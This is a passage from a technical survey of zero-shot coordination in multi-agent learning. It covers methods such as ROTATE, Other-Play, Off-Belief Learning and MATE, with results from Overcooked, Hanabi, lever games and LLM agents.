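In the corner game above, an ego agent that always goes to A has a regret of 10 with a partner at B and 2 with a partner at C. The algorithm would therefore start with a partner at B. It trains the ego agent with that partner, looks for a new partner with high regret, and repeats. It also keeps every earlier partner in a store and draws training partners evenly from it, so the ego agent doesn't forget how to play with them. Without the store, scores fell on five of the six tasks in the main tests.

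This search can produce useless partners. A partner might play well with its own best response but ruin the game as soon as anyone does something else. Its regret would be high, but the ego agent could learn little, because nothing it did after its first mistake would earn any points. ROTATE therefore measures regret from situations throughout the game, including those the ego agent reaches by playing differently from the best response. It also rewards a partner for how much a best response could still earn from those situations, so a partner that makes the ego agent fail has to leave it a way to succeed.

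The effect appears in a small game where two players choose heads, tails or sabotage for up to five rounds. They score 1 if they match on heads or tails, and 0 if one chooses heads and the other tails. If either chooses sabotage, they lose a point and the game ends. There are 341 possible histories after which a player still has to choose. When training measured regret only from the start of the game, the final partner was almost certain to choose sabotage after more than a third of these histories, while ROTATE's final partner almost never chose it.

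In the main tests, ROTATE scored highest on five of the six tasks, which were an object-collecting game and five Overcooked kitchens. The exception was the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, where the cooks work in separate halves and can score well without much cooperation. A method that simply generated the most damaging partners did best there but came last in the two tasks where the players most needed each other.

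The choice of test partners also affected the comparison. Each task had 9 to 13 partners, including self-play agents, hand-written programs and partners generated by another method. Fictitious Co-Play did especially well with the self-play agents, which resemble its own training partners, so testing with those agents alone would have made it look better. ROTATE's scores were more even across partner types. ROTATE also matched or beat its rivals when paired with models of human play, but the paper reports no study with people.

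### Can varied kitchens replace varied partners?

All of these methods vary the partner and keep the game the same. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, did the opposite. Their agent trains only with itself, but in a different environment each time. If $m$ is an environment drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{M}$ and $J(\pi,p;m)$ is the score in that environment, the method, called Cross-Environment Cooperation, maximises

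$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M}}\big[J(\pi,\pi;m)\big]$$

They first tried it on a grid where two agents start on opposite sides and must reach different goals. In the basic version, both goals are equally far from both agents, so self-play settles on an arbitrary rule such as "red goes up and blue goes down". Agents from separate runs then often head for the same goal. Agents trained with random starting points and goals scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on this version, which they had not trained on, compared with 0.955 for a perfect partner. Fictitious Co-Play did better than ordinary self-play on the layout it had trained on, but failed when the goals moved by even a few squares.

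A likely explanation is that the rule "red goes up" stops working when the goals can be anywhere. An agent that has to handle every layout needs a more general rule, and separate training runs are more likely to produce the same one.

Jha and colleagues then built a program that can generate about $10^{17}$ different Overcooked kitchens, and trained agents in them for three billion steps, leaving out the five standard kitchens. Agents from separate runs still worked together better in those five kitchens than agents that had trained there with Fictitious Co-Play or self-play. In 100 other new kitchens, the agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play in a single kitchen scored zero.

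The human study involved 80 people, half in Coordination Ring and half in Counter Circuit. The Cross-Environment Cooperation agent had never seen either kitchen, but it scored higher with people than the Fictitious Co-Play agent, which had trained there. It scored lower than E3T, which had also trained in the test kitchens. E3T is a self-play method that adds random actions to the partner's play and learns to predict what the partner will do. People nevertheless rated the Cross-Environment Cooperation agent more highly than E3T, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that its tendency to get out of the way may have lowered its score when people were using a poor strategy.

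The advantage over Fictitious Co-Play did not hold up in a later comparison. Kang and colleagues trained both methods again and paired agents from separate runs:

| Kitchen | Cross-Environment Cooperation | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 52 | 107 |
| Coordination Ring | 175 | 166 |
| Cramped Room | 219 | 227 |
| Forced Coordination | 81 | 140 |

A lack of training doesn't explain Cross-Environment Cooperation's lower scores, since it again had three billion training steps, while Fictitious Co-Play had 30 million. It also had the harder task of playing in new kitchens. Still, the results conflict on whether varied kitchens are better than varied partners, and the answer seems to depend on the training setup.

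### Varying the partners and the kitchens

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) reported a clearer limit on what varied environments can do. They used a foraging task in which two agents score by meeting at one of two goals and staying there. They trained agents with many goal positions, then tested them with new positions, new partners or both.

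Self-play and Fictitious Co-Play agents trained with one pair of goal positions failed when the goals moved. Cross-Environment Cooperation agents handled new positions well with a familiar partner but did worse with an unfamiliar one. Moving the goals during training had not stopped separate runs from developing incompatible conventions. It would explain this if some runs learned "go to the goal on the left" and others "go to the goal on the right", since both rules work wherever the goals are. Most pairs in Shih and colleagues' human study followed a left-or-right rule.

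Zhang and colleagues therefore vary both. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, first trains a population of self-play agents across many environments and saves each one at early, middle and late stages, as Fictitious Co-Play does. It then trains the ego agent with this population $\mathcal{P}$, again across many environments:

$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M},\; p \sim \mathcal{P}}\big[J(\pi,p;m)\big]$$

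Each task therefore combines a partner and an environment, as in Jing and colleagues' benchmark. The ego agent also learns to predict the next state of the game from what it has seen and its own action, which it can only do well if it anticipates what its partner will do. In the foraging task with new positions and new partners, the Cross-Environment Co-Play agent scored about twice as high as the Cross-Environment Cooperation agent.

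In Overcooked, the training population came from six agents and their saved versions, and two other agents were held back for testing. The ego agent had also never trained in the five standard kitchens or the 100 generated ones. It did best on average in the standard kitchens, both with agents from separate runs and with models of human play. It also beat Cross-Environment Cooperation in the generated kitchens, where agents trained in only one kitchen failed.

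Zhang and colleagues then recruited 73 people to play 200-step games with six agents in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Cross-Environment Co-Play scored significantly higher than each of the other five, including Fictitious Co-Play and Cross-Environment Cooperation. People also found it more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. The six did not include E3T, which had scored highest in Jha and colleagues' human study.

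The ego agent's memory contained some information about its partner's skill. A simple classifier could tell from this memory whether the partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and it became more accurate as the game went on. When the researchers applied the same classifier to games with people, its estimates loosely matched how much Overcooked experience the players reported. The agent also acted differently depending on its partner's skill. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was well trained, and in a pot closer to completion if not.

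The gain does not come from more varied behaviour in the training population. Zhang and colleagues measured how much the training partners in each population differed in the actions they chose in the same situations. Their own population scored 0.299, about the same as Fictitious Co-Play's 0.309. CoMeDi, a method that deliberately looks for varied partners, scored 0.429, but its ego agent did worse. The comparison isn't a clean test, because the CoMeDi agent trained in one kitchen at a time and had no prediction task. The result is still consistent with Rahman and colleagues' argument that differences in behaviour are a poor measure of what an agent can learn from a population.

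Kang and colleagues use State-Blocked Coordination to get some of the benefits of varied environments without changing the kitchen. A training partner loses points for being in or near a randomly chosen state, such as standing in one part of a corridor, so it has to find another way to do its job, as if something were blocking its path. The ego agent trains in the ordinary game, partly with these partners and partly with copies of itself, and isn't told which states its partner is avoiding. The method chooses essential states less often as training goes on, because a partner that avoids the only stack of plates can't do much.

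One test of State-Blocked Coordination used a game where four agents have to reach four different goals, which they can divide among themselves in 24 ways. Agents from separate training runs averaged 957 points together, compared with 236 for Fictitious Co-Play, the next best method. State-Blocked Coordination also scored highest with 40 human partners in all five standard Overcooked kitchens. Penalising a state resembles giving the partner a hidden preference, but the designer doesn't have to list the relevant events in advance.

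### Unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations?

An agent may score better with strangers because it has learned to cope with situations that its own play never produced, rather than because it has learned more about other people's conventions. If a person leaves a plate on an unusual counter, an agent that has only played with copies of itself may get stuck, even though it and the person agree about what needs doing.

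*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a guessing game. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Whichever button she presses, an even-numbered bulb lights for one animal and an odd-numbered bulb for the other. Bob sees the bulb and has to name the animal, so he can get a perfect score with any Alice without a convention. Agents trained by self-play still failed with strangers, because each Bob had learned what to do only for the bulbs that his own Alice usually lit. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with everyone.

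To see how much of the trouble in Overcooked was of this kind, they trained ten self-play agents, paired them with one another and saved situations from those games. The agents then continued training with copies of themselves, but started each game from one of the saved situations. The researchers repeated this ten times. Agents from different runs never trained together, so they couldn't agree on a convention. The table gives average scores in the three kitchens where ordinary self-play agents had trouble with strangers.

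| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play, own copy | Ordinary self-play, stranger | With saved situations, own copy | With saved situations, stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Scores with strangers more than doubled in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit. Gessler and colleagues conclude that failures in Overcooked come largely from unfamiliar situations, and that the game is therefore unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. The evidence is strongest in Forced Coordination, where the gap between scores with copies and scores with strangers almost disappeared. In Coordination Ring, the gap fell only from 118 to 71, so much of it may still come from incompatible conventions.

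This limits what the earlier results can show. An untrained partner in Fictitious Co-Play leaves objects in odd places, a partner avoiding a blocked state takes unusual routes, and a generator of random kitchens constantly produces unfamiliar situations. Each method could improve scores with strangers without teaching the agent to work out how its partner plays. The human studies measure a real improvement, but they can't show how much of it comes from the kind of partner inference that meta-learning is meant to provide. Those by Jha and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues did at least use the two kitchens where some of the gap remained.

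The foraging result is harder to explain by unfamiliar situations alone. The Cross-Environment Cooperation agents could handle new goal positions, but their scores fell with new partners. This suggests a real clash of conventions, which training with a varied population helped resolve.

To test for such clashes more directly, Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens in which each cook sees only nearby squares and only one can see the recipe. In Grounded Coordination, that cook can give up points to press a button that shows the recipe to the other. Test-Time Protocol Formation has no button, but both cooks find out whether each delivery was correct, so they can work out a code as they play. Demo Cook has neither a button nor feedback, so the cook who sees the recipe has to show what to make by starting to make it. The table gives average scores for one version of each kitchen. Negative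 scores come from penalties, such as those for wrong deliveries.

| Kitchen | Self-play, own copy | Self-play, stranger | Saved situations, stranger | Other-Play, stranger | Fictitious Co-Play, stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination (simple) | 154 | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Test-Time Protocol Formation (wide) | 194 | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo Cook (simple) | 172 | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |

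Experience of more situations helped most in Demo Cook, where the partner's ordinary cooking shows what to make. It didn't help enough in the other two kitchens, where average scores with strangers stayed below zero. Fictitious Co-Play did better there, but scored far less than self-play agents did with their own copies. Its population was fairly small, and a larger one might have helped. The second kitchen is the closest to a test of what meta-learning is meant to achieve, because no fixed code will work with every stranger and the agents have to use feedback to agree on one. Zhang and colleagues suggest this benchmark as a further test for Cross-Environment Co-Play, which has so far been tested with people only in kitchens where both players can see everything.

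## What if the partner's designer faces the same choice?

A designer's choice of learning algorithm for a robot cook doesn't affect which kitchens it will work in, but it may affect which partners it will work with. If two companies build robots that will meet in narrow corridors, each wants its robot to work well with the other's, so each designs its robot according to what it expects the other to build. The partner distribution then depends on how the ego agent is designed, but the usual translation of partners into tasks requires that it doesn't.

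This is why Hu and colleagues, in their narrow form of zero-shot coordination, look for a learning rule that all the designers should adopt.

### From a given distribution to a consistent choice

In ordinary meta-learning, the designer looks for a policy $\pi$ that does well on average with partners from a given distribution $\mathcal{P}$, where $J(\pi,p)$ is the expected score with partner $p$:

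$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathcal{P}}\big[J(\pi,p)\big]$$

When both sides are designing agents, the choice is between training methods. Let $\sigma$ be a training method. Training involves chance, so $\sigma$ produces a distribution over policies. If one designer uses $\sigma$ and the other uses $\sigma'$, their agents can expect to score

$$U(\sigma,\sigma') = \mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim \sigma,\; p \sim \sigma'}\big[J(\pi,p)\big]$$

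The designers want a method $\sigma^*$ that neither would gain by abandoning alone:

$$U(\sigma^*,\sigma^*) \ge U(\sigma,\sigma^*) \quad \text{for every } \sigma$$

Game theorists call this an equilibrium. The partner distribution is now produced by $\sigma^*$, so the designers determine it when they choose a method. A game can have many equilibria, and the designers want the one with the highest score.

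Designers could coordinate easily if they could share anything they liked, because they could agree that every agent pulls lever seven. Hu and colleagues therefore assume that designers share a training method but no names for the actions, observations or states. Treutlein and colleagues formalize this as *label-free coordination*. Each designer receives a copy of the game with the labels randomly shuffled and trains a pair of agents on it. One agent from each pair then plays in the original game. A rule about "lever seven" is useless because lever seven in one copy may be lever two in the other.

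### Ten levers and one round

Hu and colleagues' main example changes one number in the lever game. If both players pull the same lever, nine of the ten levers still give 1 point, but the tenth gives only 0.9. The players choose once, at the same time.

Self-play always settles on one of the nine levers worth 1 point. An agent and its copy score 1, but agents from separate runs choose the same lever only about one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. If both designers instead have their agents choose the one lever worth 0.9, the pair scores 0.9 every time. Self-play would never find this solution, because agents that train together can score 1 by settling on any of the other levers.

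A large population of self-play partners doesn't help, because none of them pulls the 0.9 lever and an agent that pulls it scores nothing. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the best response to this population is to pick at random among the other nine. Picking at random is also the best reply to a partner who does the same, and the 0.9 lever is the best reply to a partner who pulls it, so both are equilibria. Meta-learning doesn't select between them, because it only finds the best reply to the population it is given.

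Copying the partner's first pull works well over fifty rounds, but adapting doesn't help in a one-round game either, because the agent has no earlier pull to copy.

A designer could still treat the other designer's choice as an unknown fact and give it a probability, as with any other task. Let $x$ be the probability that the partner pulls the 0.9 lever, and suppose it otherwise picks one of the other nine levers at random. The 0.9 lever then earns $0.9x$ on average and each of the others earns $(1-x)/9$, so $x$ only has to be above about 11% for the 0.9 lever to be better. But the designer can't estimate $x$ from earlier tasks if no one has built the other agents yet, and $x$ depends on how the other designer reasons, including what that designer expects of this one.

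### Training with relabelled copies

Hu and colleagues' own method, Other-Play, uses the *symmetries* of the game. A symmetry is a relabelling that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping two levers that each pay 1 is a symmetry, but swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. Let $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ be the two players' parts of a policy, and let $\phi(\pi^2)$ be the second part after relabelling. Other-Play maximises the average score over all symmetries $\phi$:

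$$J_{\mathrm{OP}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\big]$$

In the lever game, relabelling spreads the partner's choice evenly over the nine equal levers and leaves the 0.9 lever alone. If both players pull the 0.9 lever with probability $q$, the objective is

$$0.9\,q^2 + \tfrac{1}{9}(1-q)^2$$

This is 0.11 when $q=0$ and 0.9 when $q=1$, and no value in between does better. Other-Play therefore chooses the 0.9 lever.

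The method resembles multi-task learning in that each relabelling acts as a separate training partner. But these partners are relabelled copies of the policy being trained, so the partner distribution changes whenever the policy does.

Hu and colleagues claim that Other-Play is the best equilibrium among training methods. If one designer uses it, the other can do no better than to use it too, and no other equilibrium gives a higher score. They argue that a method without labels can't favour one version of a policy over its relabelled versions, so it must produce all of them equally often. Two designers can therefore expect at most the score of the best such even mixture, which is the one Other-Play finds.

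In Hanabi, the five colours are interchangeable. Hu and colleagues gave each player its own random renaming of the colours in every training game and otherwise left the self-play method unchanged. They also tried additionally training the network to predict whether each of its cards is ready to play, safe to discard or neither. As in the self-play test, they trained twelve agents with each method.

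| Training method | Own copy | Agent from another run |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play barely lowered scores in games between copies of the same agent and greatly raised cross-play scores. The prediction task, which has nothing to do with symmetry, raised cross-play scores slightly more. Hu and colleagues suggest that this task leads agents to act on the information they actually have about their cards.

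The twenty board game players averaged 9.15 points with a self-play agent and 15.75 with the Other-Play agent, which was trained with both additions. They lost all their lives in 85% of games with the self-play agent and 45% with the Other-Play agent. On the same deck, the Other-Play agent's team scored higher in 15 of 20 comparisons and lower in three.

### When relabelling leaves a choice open

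Treutlein and colleagues found a gap in the equilibrium argument, which assumes that Other-Play has only one best policy. Some games have several best policies that don't work together.

Their example has two levers and two rounds. The players score 1 point if they match and lose 1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other pulled. They have to guess in the first round. If they match, they can coordinate in the second by both repeating their pull or both switching levers. If they miss, they guess again. Both plans average 0.5 points, and no relabelling of the levers turns one into the other, so both are optimal under Other-Play. But if one player repeats and the other switches, every match in the first round is followed by a miss in the second, and the average falls to −0.5. A method that learns each plan half the time therefore averages zero when players from separate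 runs are paired.

The same thing seems to happen in Hanabi. Shuffling the colours rules out "red means play your first card", but a convention such as "any colour hint means play your fifth card" works under every shuffle, and one of Hu and colleagues' agents had learned it. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that this may explain the gap of more than eight points that remained when Other-Play was used without the prediction task. Later Hanabi experiments with Other-Play support this explanation. Agents normally learned to signal with rank hints, but agents given an extra reward for colour hints early in training learned to signal with colours. When the two kinds of agent were paired, they averaged 4.05 points.

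Treutlein and colleagues propose breaking ties in a way that both designers will reproduce. Each designer trains several policies with Other-Play, scores each one, and keeps the highest-scoring policy. The score can't depend on labels, so their program first renames every action and observation by the order in which it appeared. It then feeds the resulting record of play to a neural network with fixed random weights. With 32 policies to choose from, agents from separate runs came close to the best possible reward in this game. Treutlein and colleagues also prove that Other-Play with tie-breaking is optimal for label-free coordination and is an equilibrium.

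They still find this answer unsatisfactory. The random network helps only because both designers use the same one, so it is an arbitrary convention about how to choose conventions. Another of their examples suggests that the best label-free policy may itself be unreasonable. In a similar lever game, one of the two players has an unrelated extra task at the end. Other-Play uses this difference to decide which player should change levers after a miss. Two strangers would have no good reason to use the extra task that way, and would do better to guess again.

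Treutlein and colleagues propose that designers should share only high-level ideas, and no code, parameters or random seeds. They admit that they can't say exactly where an idea ends and an implementation detail begins. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested how much such details matter for Other-Play. They wrote 22 versions of the training program, varying features such as network design, learning-rate schedule and starting weights. They used each version to train eight agents to play Yokai, a recent alternative to Hanabi. They set aside the half of the versions whose agents played badly even with their own copies. Among the other eleven, agents from the same version averaged 4.89 points together and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. This is encouraging for designers who share only the idea of Other-Play, although the result comes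 from one game and from a single team that wrote every version.

### Starting from a random partner

Other-Play needs a list of the game's symmetries, but the method introduced in *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) doesn't. At every decision, the agent assumes that a random player made all the earlier moves, but that its partner will play well from then on. A random player would give any hint regardless of what it knew, so the agent can rely only on a hint's literal content. If the partner says a card is green, the agent learns only that the card is green.

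A small game shows the effect. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to say which. Alice can turn on a light at no loss, lose 5 points to remove the wall between them, or end the game and gain 1 point. The pair gains 10 points if Bob answers correctly, loses 10 if he answers wrongly, and gains half a point if he declines to answer. Pairs trained by self-play use the light as a code, but half use it for "cat" and half for "dog", so players from different pairs average zero together. Under Off-Belief Learning, Bob treats the light as meaningless. Alice therefore removes the wall, Bob names the animal he sees, and any two players trained this way earn 5 points together.

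The method has only one solution for a given starting policy and a fixed amount of randomness in the agent's choices, so every run should reach the same policy. Designers can then repeat the process, using the new policy in place of the random one to interpret earlier moves. At the second level, the agent treats a hint as a sign that a sensible player thought it worth giving. Hu and colleagues compared the levels with Other-Play in two-player Hanabi and paired each agent with a network that imitates human players.

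| Method | Own copy | Agent from another run | Imitation of human players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Even the first level, which uses no conventions at all, did better with the imitation of human players than Other-Play did.

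The method has no such advantage in a game with a single simultaneous move, because there are no earlier moves to reinterpret and it reduces to self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest ordering the players but still hiding the first player's move from the second. In the game with ten levers, this makes the result unique but poor. The second player assumes that the first pulled a lever at random, so its expected payoff is 0.1 for each ordinary lever and 0.09 for the distinctive one. It therefore picks one of the nine ordinary levers at random. The first player's best reply is to do the same, and they match one time in nine.

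A simpler method that now holds the record in Hanabi has the same weakness. Standard training gives agents a small entropy bonus for keeping their choices random. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) prove in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* that, in an idealised version of training, a large enough bonus leads every run to the same policy, which respects all the game's symmetries. After training, the agent takes the action it rates highest. Raising the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 increased cross-play scores in two-player Hanabi from 15.45 to 24.45; the best earlier result was 24.30.

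But a large bonus also makes each agent learn what works with a fairly random partner. This helps when the safe action earns a reward whatever the partner does. The 0.9 lever earns a reward only if the partner pulls it too, so with a nearly random partner it still looks slightly worse than the others. Forkel and colleagues report similar failures. In their version of the cat-and-dog game, a large enough bonus leads agents to remove the wall when the penalty for doing so is 3 points. When the penalty is 8, they take the 1 point for ending the game, although removing the wall would leave them with 2. In Yokai, a bonus large enough to make agents from separate runs compatible left them unable to play well at all.

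### When designers have different versions of the game

All these methods assume that the designers train on exactly the same game. In the lever game, an error in one simulator could make Other-Play fail. If the 0.9 lever is lever three in one designer's copy and lever eight in the other's, both designers can apply the method correctly and their agents will still never choose the same lever.

Meta-learning has more to offer here. Anwar, Pandian and colleagues (2024), in *Noisy Zero-Shot Coordination*, give the example of rescue robots from different manufacturers, whose designers each have a slightly different picture of the disaster area. In their model, chance draws a true game $E$ from a distribution of games. The two agents see distorted versions of it, $E_1$ and $E_2$, but their actions earn rewards in $E$. Training looks for a policy that does well across all three draws:

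$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{E,\,E_1,\,E_2}\;\mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[J\big(\pi(\cdot \mid E_1),\; p(\cdot \mid E_2);\; E\big)\Big]$$

The designers no longer need to know the exact game, but they do need to know how likely each game is and how the distortions arise. Anwar and colleagues show that this is an ordinary coordination problem in a larger game, where the true game is part of the hidden state and each agent sees only its own distorted version. Designers can therefore use existing methods unchanged.

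In their noisy lever game, three levers have random values averaging 5 points, each agent sees the values with random errors, and the penalty for choosing different levers is 2 points. Agents trained with one fixed level of error coordinated well with partners who had the same level, but when one agent's view was more accurate than the other's, the pair did only as well as if both had the poorer view. Anwar and colleagues then varied the level of error during training. In a 16-round version where each agent sees its partner's last pull, agents trained this way could benefit from the better-informed partner's knowledge. When one agent saw the exact values and the other saw very inaccurate ones, the pair did about as well as if both had seen the exact values. In a single round, the broader training made little difference because the agents had no way to pass on what they knew.

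The partner's designer still matters. When an agent with the broader training was paired with one without it, the pair did hardly better than two agents without it. The lever experiments also use Other-Play to deal with symmetries. Anwar and colleagues turn uncertainty about the game into a distribution of tasks, which meta-learning needs, but both designers still have to train their agents the same way.

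### Signals that strangers can find for themselves

If all ten levers paid 1 point, Other-Play could not distinguish them and would score 0.1 on average. People would look for a hint in the situation, such as a glance towards one of the levers.

In October 2026, Benintendi and colleagues built a method called MATE around this idea. Their Card Alignment Game has five cards, and two players score a point if they choose the same one. Each player sees the colours and positions in a different random order, so they can't coordinate using a rule like "choose the red card". For seven steps before choosing, each player can see where the other's network is attending. MATE adds this *attention map*, translated into the viewer's own arrangement of the cards, to Other-Play. During training, it also rewards an agent for attending to objects, and in particular to those its partner is about to attend to.

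MATE agents from separate runs chose the same card 82% of the time, compared with 20% for Other-Play alone, which is no better than chance. A larger entropy bonus didn't help either. All of MATE's parts were necessary. Without Other-Play, agents matched perfectly with their own copies but only by chance with agents from other runs, because they went back to arbitrary conventions. Removing either the view of the partner's attention or the reward for attending to objects left agents no better than chance with any partner.

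The gains were smaller in a more realistic game. In the simple Demo Cook kitchen, where one cook has to show the other what to make, MATE averaged 132 points with strangers, compared with 117 for Other-Play and 125 for training with a large entropy bonus. The entropy-bonus scores varied so much between runs that MATE's lead over that method is uncertain. The cooks' views overlapped about two-thirds of the time, but on average they shared only 11 of the 50 squares that each could see, which limited how much each could learn from the other's attention.

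Agents built on language models also get hints from the wording of the game's description. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps. In the cat-and-dog game, models from different companies scored well below the 5 points that removing the wall guarantees. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, noted that there was no real reason to prefer one code, then decided that "on" would usually mean "cat". GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "dog" to be the natural meaning. Models that wrote programs to play the game often relied on alphabetical order, which depends on the language of the description. "Cat" comes before "dog" in English, but the German "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat).

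The wording of a game can also create a conflict where the payoffs alone would determine the choice. In one of Hayler and colleagues' games, one lever is worth 1.01 points and another is marked with a big red arrow. Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever worth more, while Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs. Newer models weren't consistently better at coordinating with strangers. Claude Opus 5 removed the wall more often when it reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it much less often than GPT-5.2 had.

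Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text, a *coordination-friendly definition*, and include it in every agent's instructions. Their first version tells agents to avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. Agents given this version consistently removed the wall in the cat-and-dog game. Hayler and colleagues then used meta-learning to find a better text. A language model proposed and revised definitions, and the program kept those that helped independently generated strategies work together in two training games. The resulting text tells agents to choose actions that make sense under several readings of the situation. It was shorter than the handwritten version and worked better for the model used in the search, but gains for pairs of other models were modest.

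This applies meta-learning to the rule that designers share, while the methods for adapting to partners take that rule as given. The training set was tiny, though, and the handwritten definition made agents too cautious. They took the safe option even in games where they could have formed a convention as they played.

### What designers still have to share

Each of these approaches requires both designers to adopt it. The approaches vary in what else the designers must have in common and in how much researchers have tested agents that differ in other ways.

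| Approach | What designers must share | What differed between agents in tests |
|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | The exact game and its symmetries | Random seed, network design and other training details |
| Other-Play with tie-breaking | The same, and the scoring function | Random seed |
| Off-Belief Learning | The exact game, the starting policy, the number of levels, and an order of play if moves are simultaneous | Random seed |
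| Large entropy bonus | The exact game and a similar size of bonus | Random seed and size of bonus |
| Noisy zero-shot coordination | The distribution of games and a model of the errors | Random seed and level of error |
| MATE | The game's symmetries and a way to see each other's attention | Random seed |
| Coordination-friendly definition | The text | Language model |

A fair test of each item is whether two designers could arrive at it without communicating. Anyone who reads the rules of Hanabi can see that the colours are interchangeable, and a uniformly random player is an obvious starting policy. But a designer could not infer from the rules that training should stop at the fourth level of Off-Belief Learning, or guess the weights of a random scoring network. MATE's requirement is closer to an engineering standard, like indicator lights on cars, and is reasonable if an industry can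 agree on it. However, an attention map from one company's network may have no counterpart in another's.

By this test, Other-Play requires relatively little, at least in games whose symmetries are easy to list, and there is better evidence for it than for the other methods that separately written programs will be compatible. But designers can't learn from experiments of this kind whether other designers will use the same method. If others use different methods, an agent can perform badly with their agents, as the Off-Belief agent that Nekoei and colleagues tested did in Hanabi.

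## What if the partner is learning too?

Two agents that have each learned to adapt to strangers can do worse together than either does with a partner who never changes. In the lever game with five levers and fifty rounds, copying the partner's last pull earns 49.2 points on average if the partner always pulls the same lever. Two copying agents average 10, the same as two agents pulling levers at random, because they keep swapping levers unless they match in the first round.

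Partners who adapt fit the comparison with tasks only if training covers the ways they adapt. An agent trained only with stubborn partners has had no reason to learn how to respond to one who copies. But trained agents don't always fail badly with adaptive partners. For example, Charakorn and colleagues' meta-learning agents still averaged 30 points with one another in their version of the game.

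### Who should move?

The copying agents fail because they always make the same choice at the same time, like two people on a pavement who keep stepping aside in the same direction. They can avoid this if each flips its own coin after a miss to decide whether to stay on its lever or move to its partner's, and stays after a match. They then match as soon as one moves and the other stays, which has a probability of one half in each round after a miss. On average, they miss 1.6 rounds, including the first, and score 48.4 points.

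The table gives the average score for each combination of habits. All the agents stay where they are after a match.

| Ego agent after a miss | Partner stays | Partner copies | Partner tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | 10 | 49.2 | 48.4 |
| Copies | 49.2 | 10 | 48.4 |
| Tosses a coin | 48.4 | 48.4 | 48.4 |

An agent that knew its partner's habit could gain 0.8 points by not tossing a coin, but an agent that guessed the habit wrong could lose nearly 40.

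Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021), in *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, work out which rule produces a match soonest on average. They allow only rules that treat all levers and both players alike at the start, much as in label-free coordination. With five levers, one rule is slightly better than the coin. After a first miss, both agents should choose at random among the three levers neither has tried. If they miss again, both should pull the one lever still untried. With this rule they match after 2⅓ rounds on average, compared with 2.6 for the coin, and earn about 48.7 points over fifty rounds. With six or more levers, the coin is best because two agents are less likely to pick the same untried lever, while their chance of matching by tossing coins is still one half.

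But both agents need to follow the same rule. If one avoids the tried levers and the other tosses a coin, they will certainly miss in the second round. Kuusisto and Rönnholm argue that this problem disappears when exactly one rule is optimal, which is true for every number of levers except four. That helps only if both agents aim for the earliest match on average and have worked out the optimal rule. Tossing a coin can also fail in practice, because two computers running the same random number generator in step would get the same result on every toss and never match.

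### Using a match as a precedent

The economists Haller and Crawford (1990) studied this problem in *Learning How to Cooperate*, long before researchers trained neural networks to play such games. Their players have identical preferences but don't know how their partner will choose among equally good solutions. In the simplest case, with two actions, the players choose at random until they match, then use the match as a precedent for later rounds. In some games, players should even choose an action that always yields a lower payoff in the current round than some alternative, because it may create a useful precedent.

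Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, object that players can follow a precedent in more than one way. After a match, both could keep pulling the same lever or alternate between two levers, an ambiguity like the one Treutlein and colleagues later found in Other-Play. Goyal and Janssen conclude that players need some existing convention to learn a new one.

A preference for simple plans might be a sufficient convention, since repeating an action is simpler than alternating. In *Symmetric play in repeated allocation games*, Kuzmics, Palfrey and Rogers (2012) use simplicity and efficiency to identify the strategies players are likely to settle on in a related class of games, and their experiments support many aspects of this theory.

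An agent could also keep a belief about its partner's whole strategy, including how the partner learns. Goyal and Janssen discuss a 1993 result by Kalai and Lehrer, who showed that two players who do this will eventually predict each other correctly if each gave some probability to the other's actual strategy from the start. If they didn't, they may never predict each other correctly, however much evidence they see. Suppose there are two levers, and the ego agent is sure that its partner will sooner or later settle on lever one. It gives a probability of 2/3 to the partner starting there, 2/9 to the partner settling there after one pull of lever two, 2/27 after two pulls, and so on. But the partner always pulls lever two. However many times this happens, Bayes' rule still gives a probability of 2/3 that the partner will switch in the next round, so the ego agent pulls lever one forever and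 never scores.

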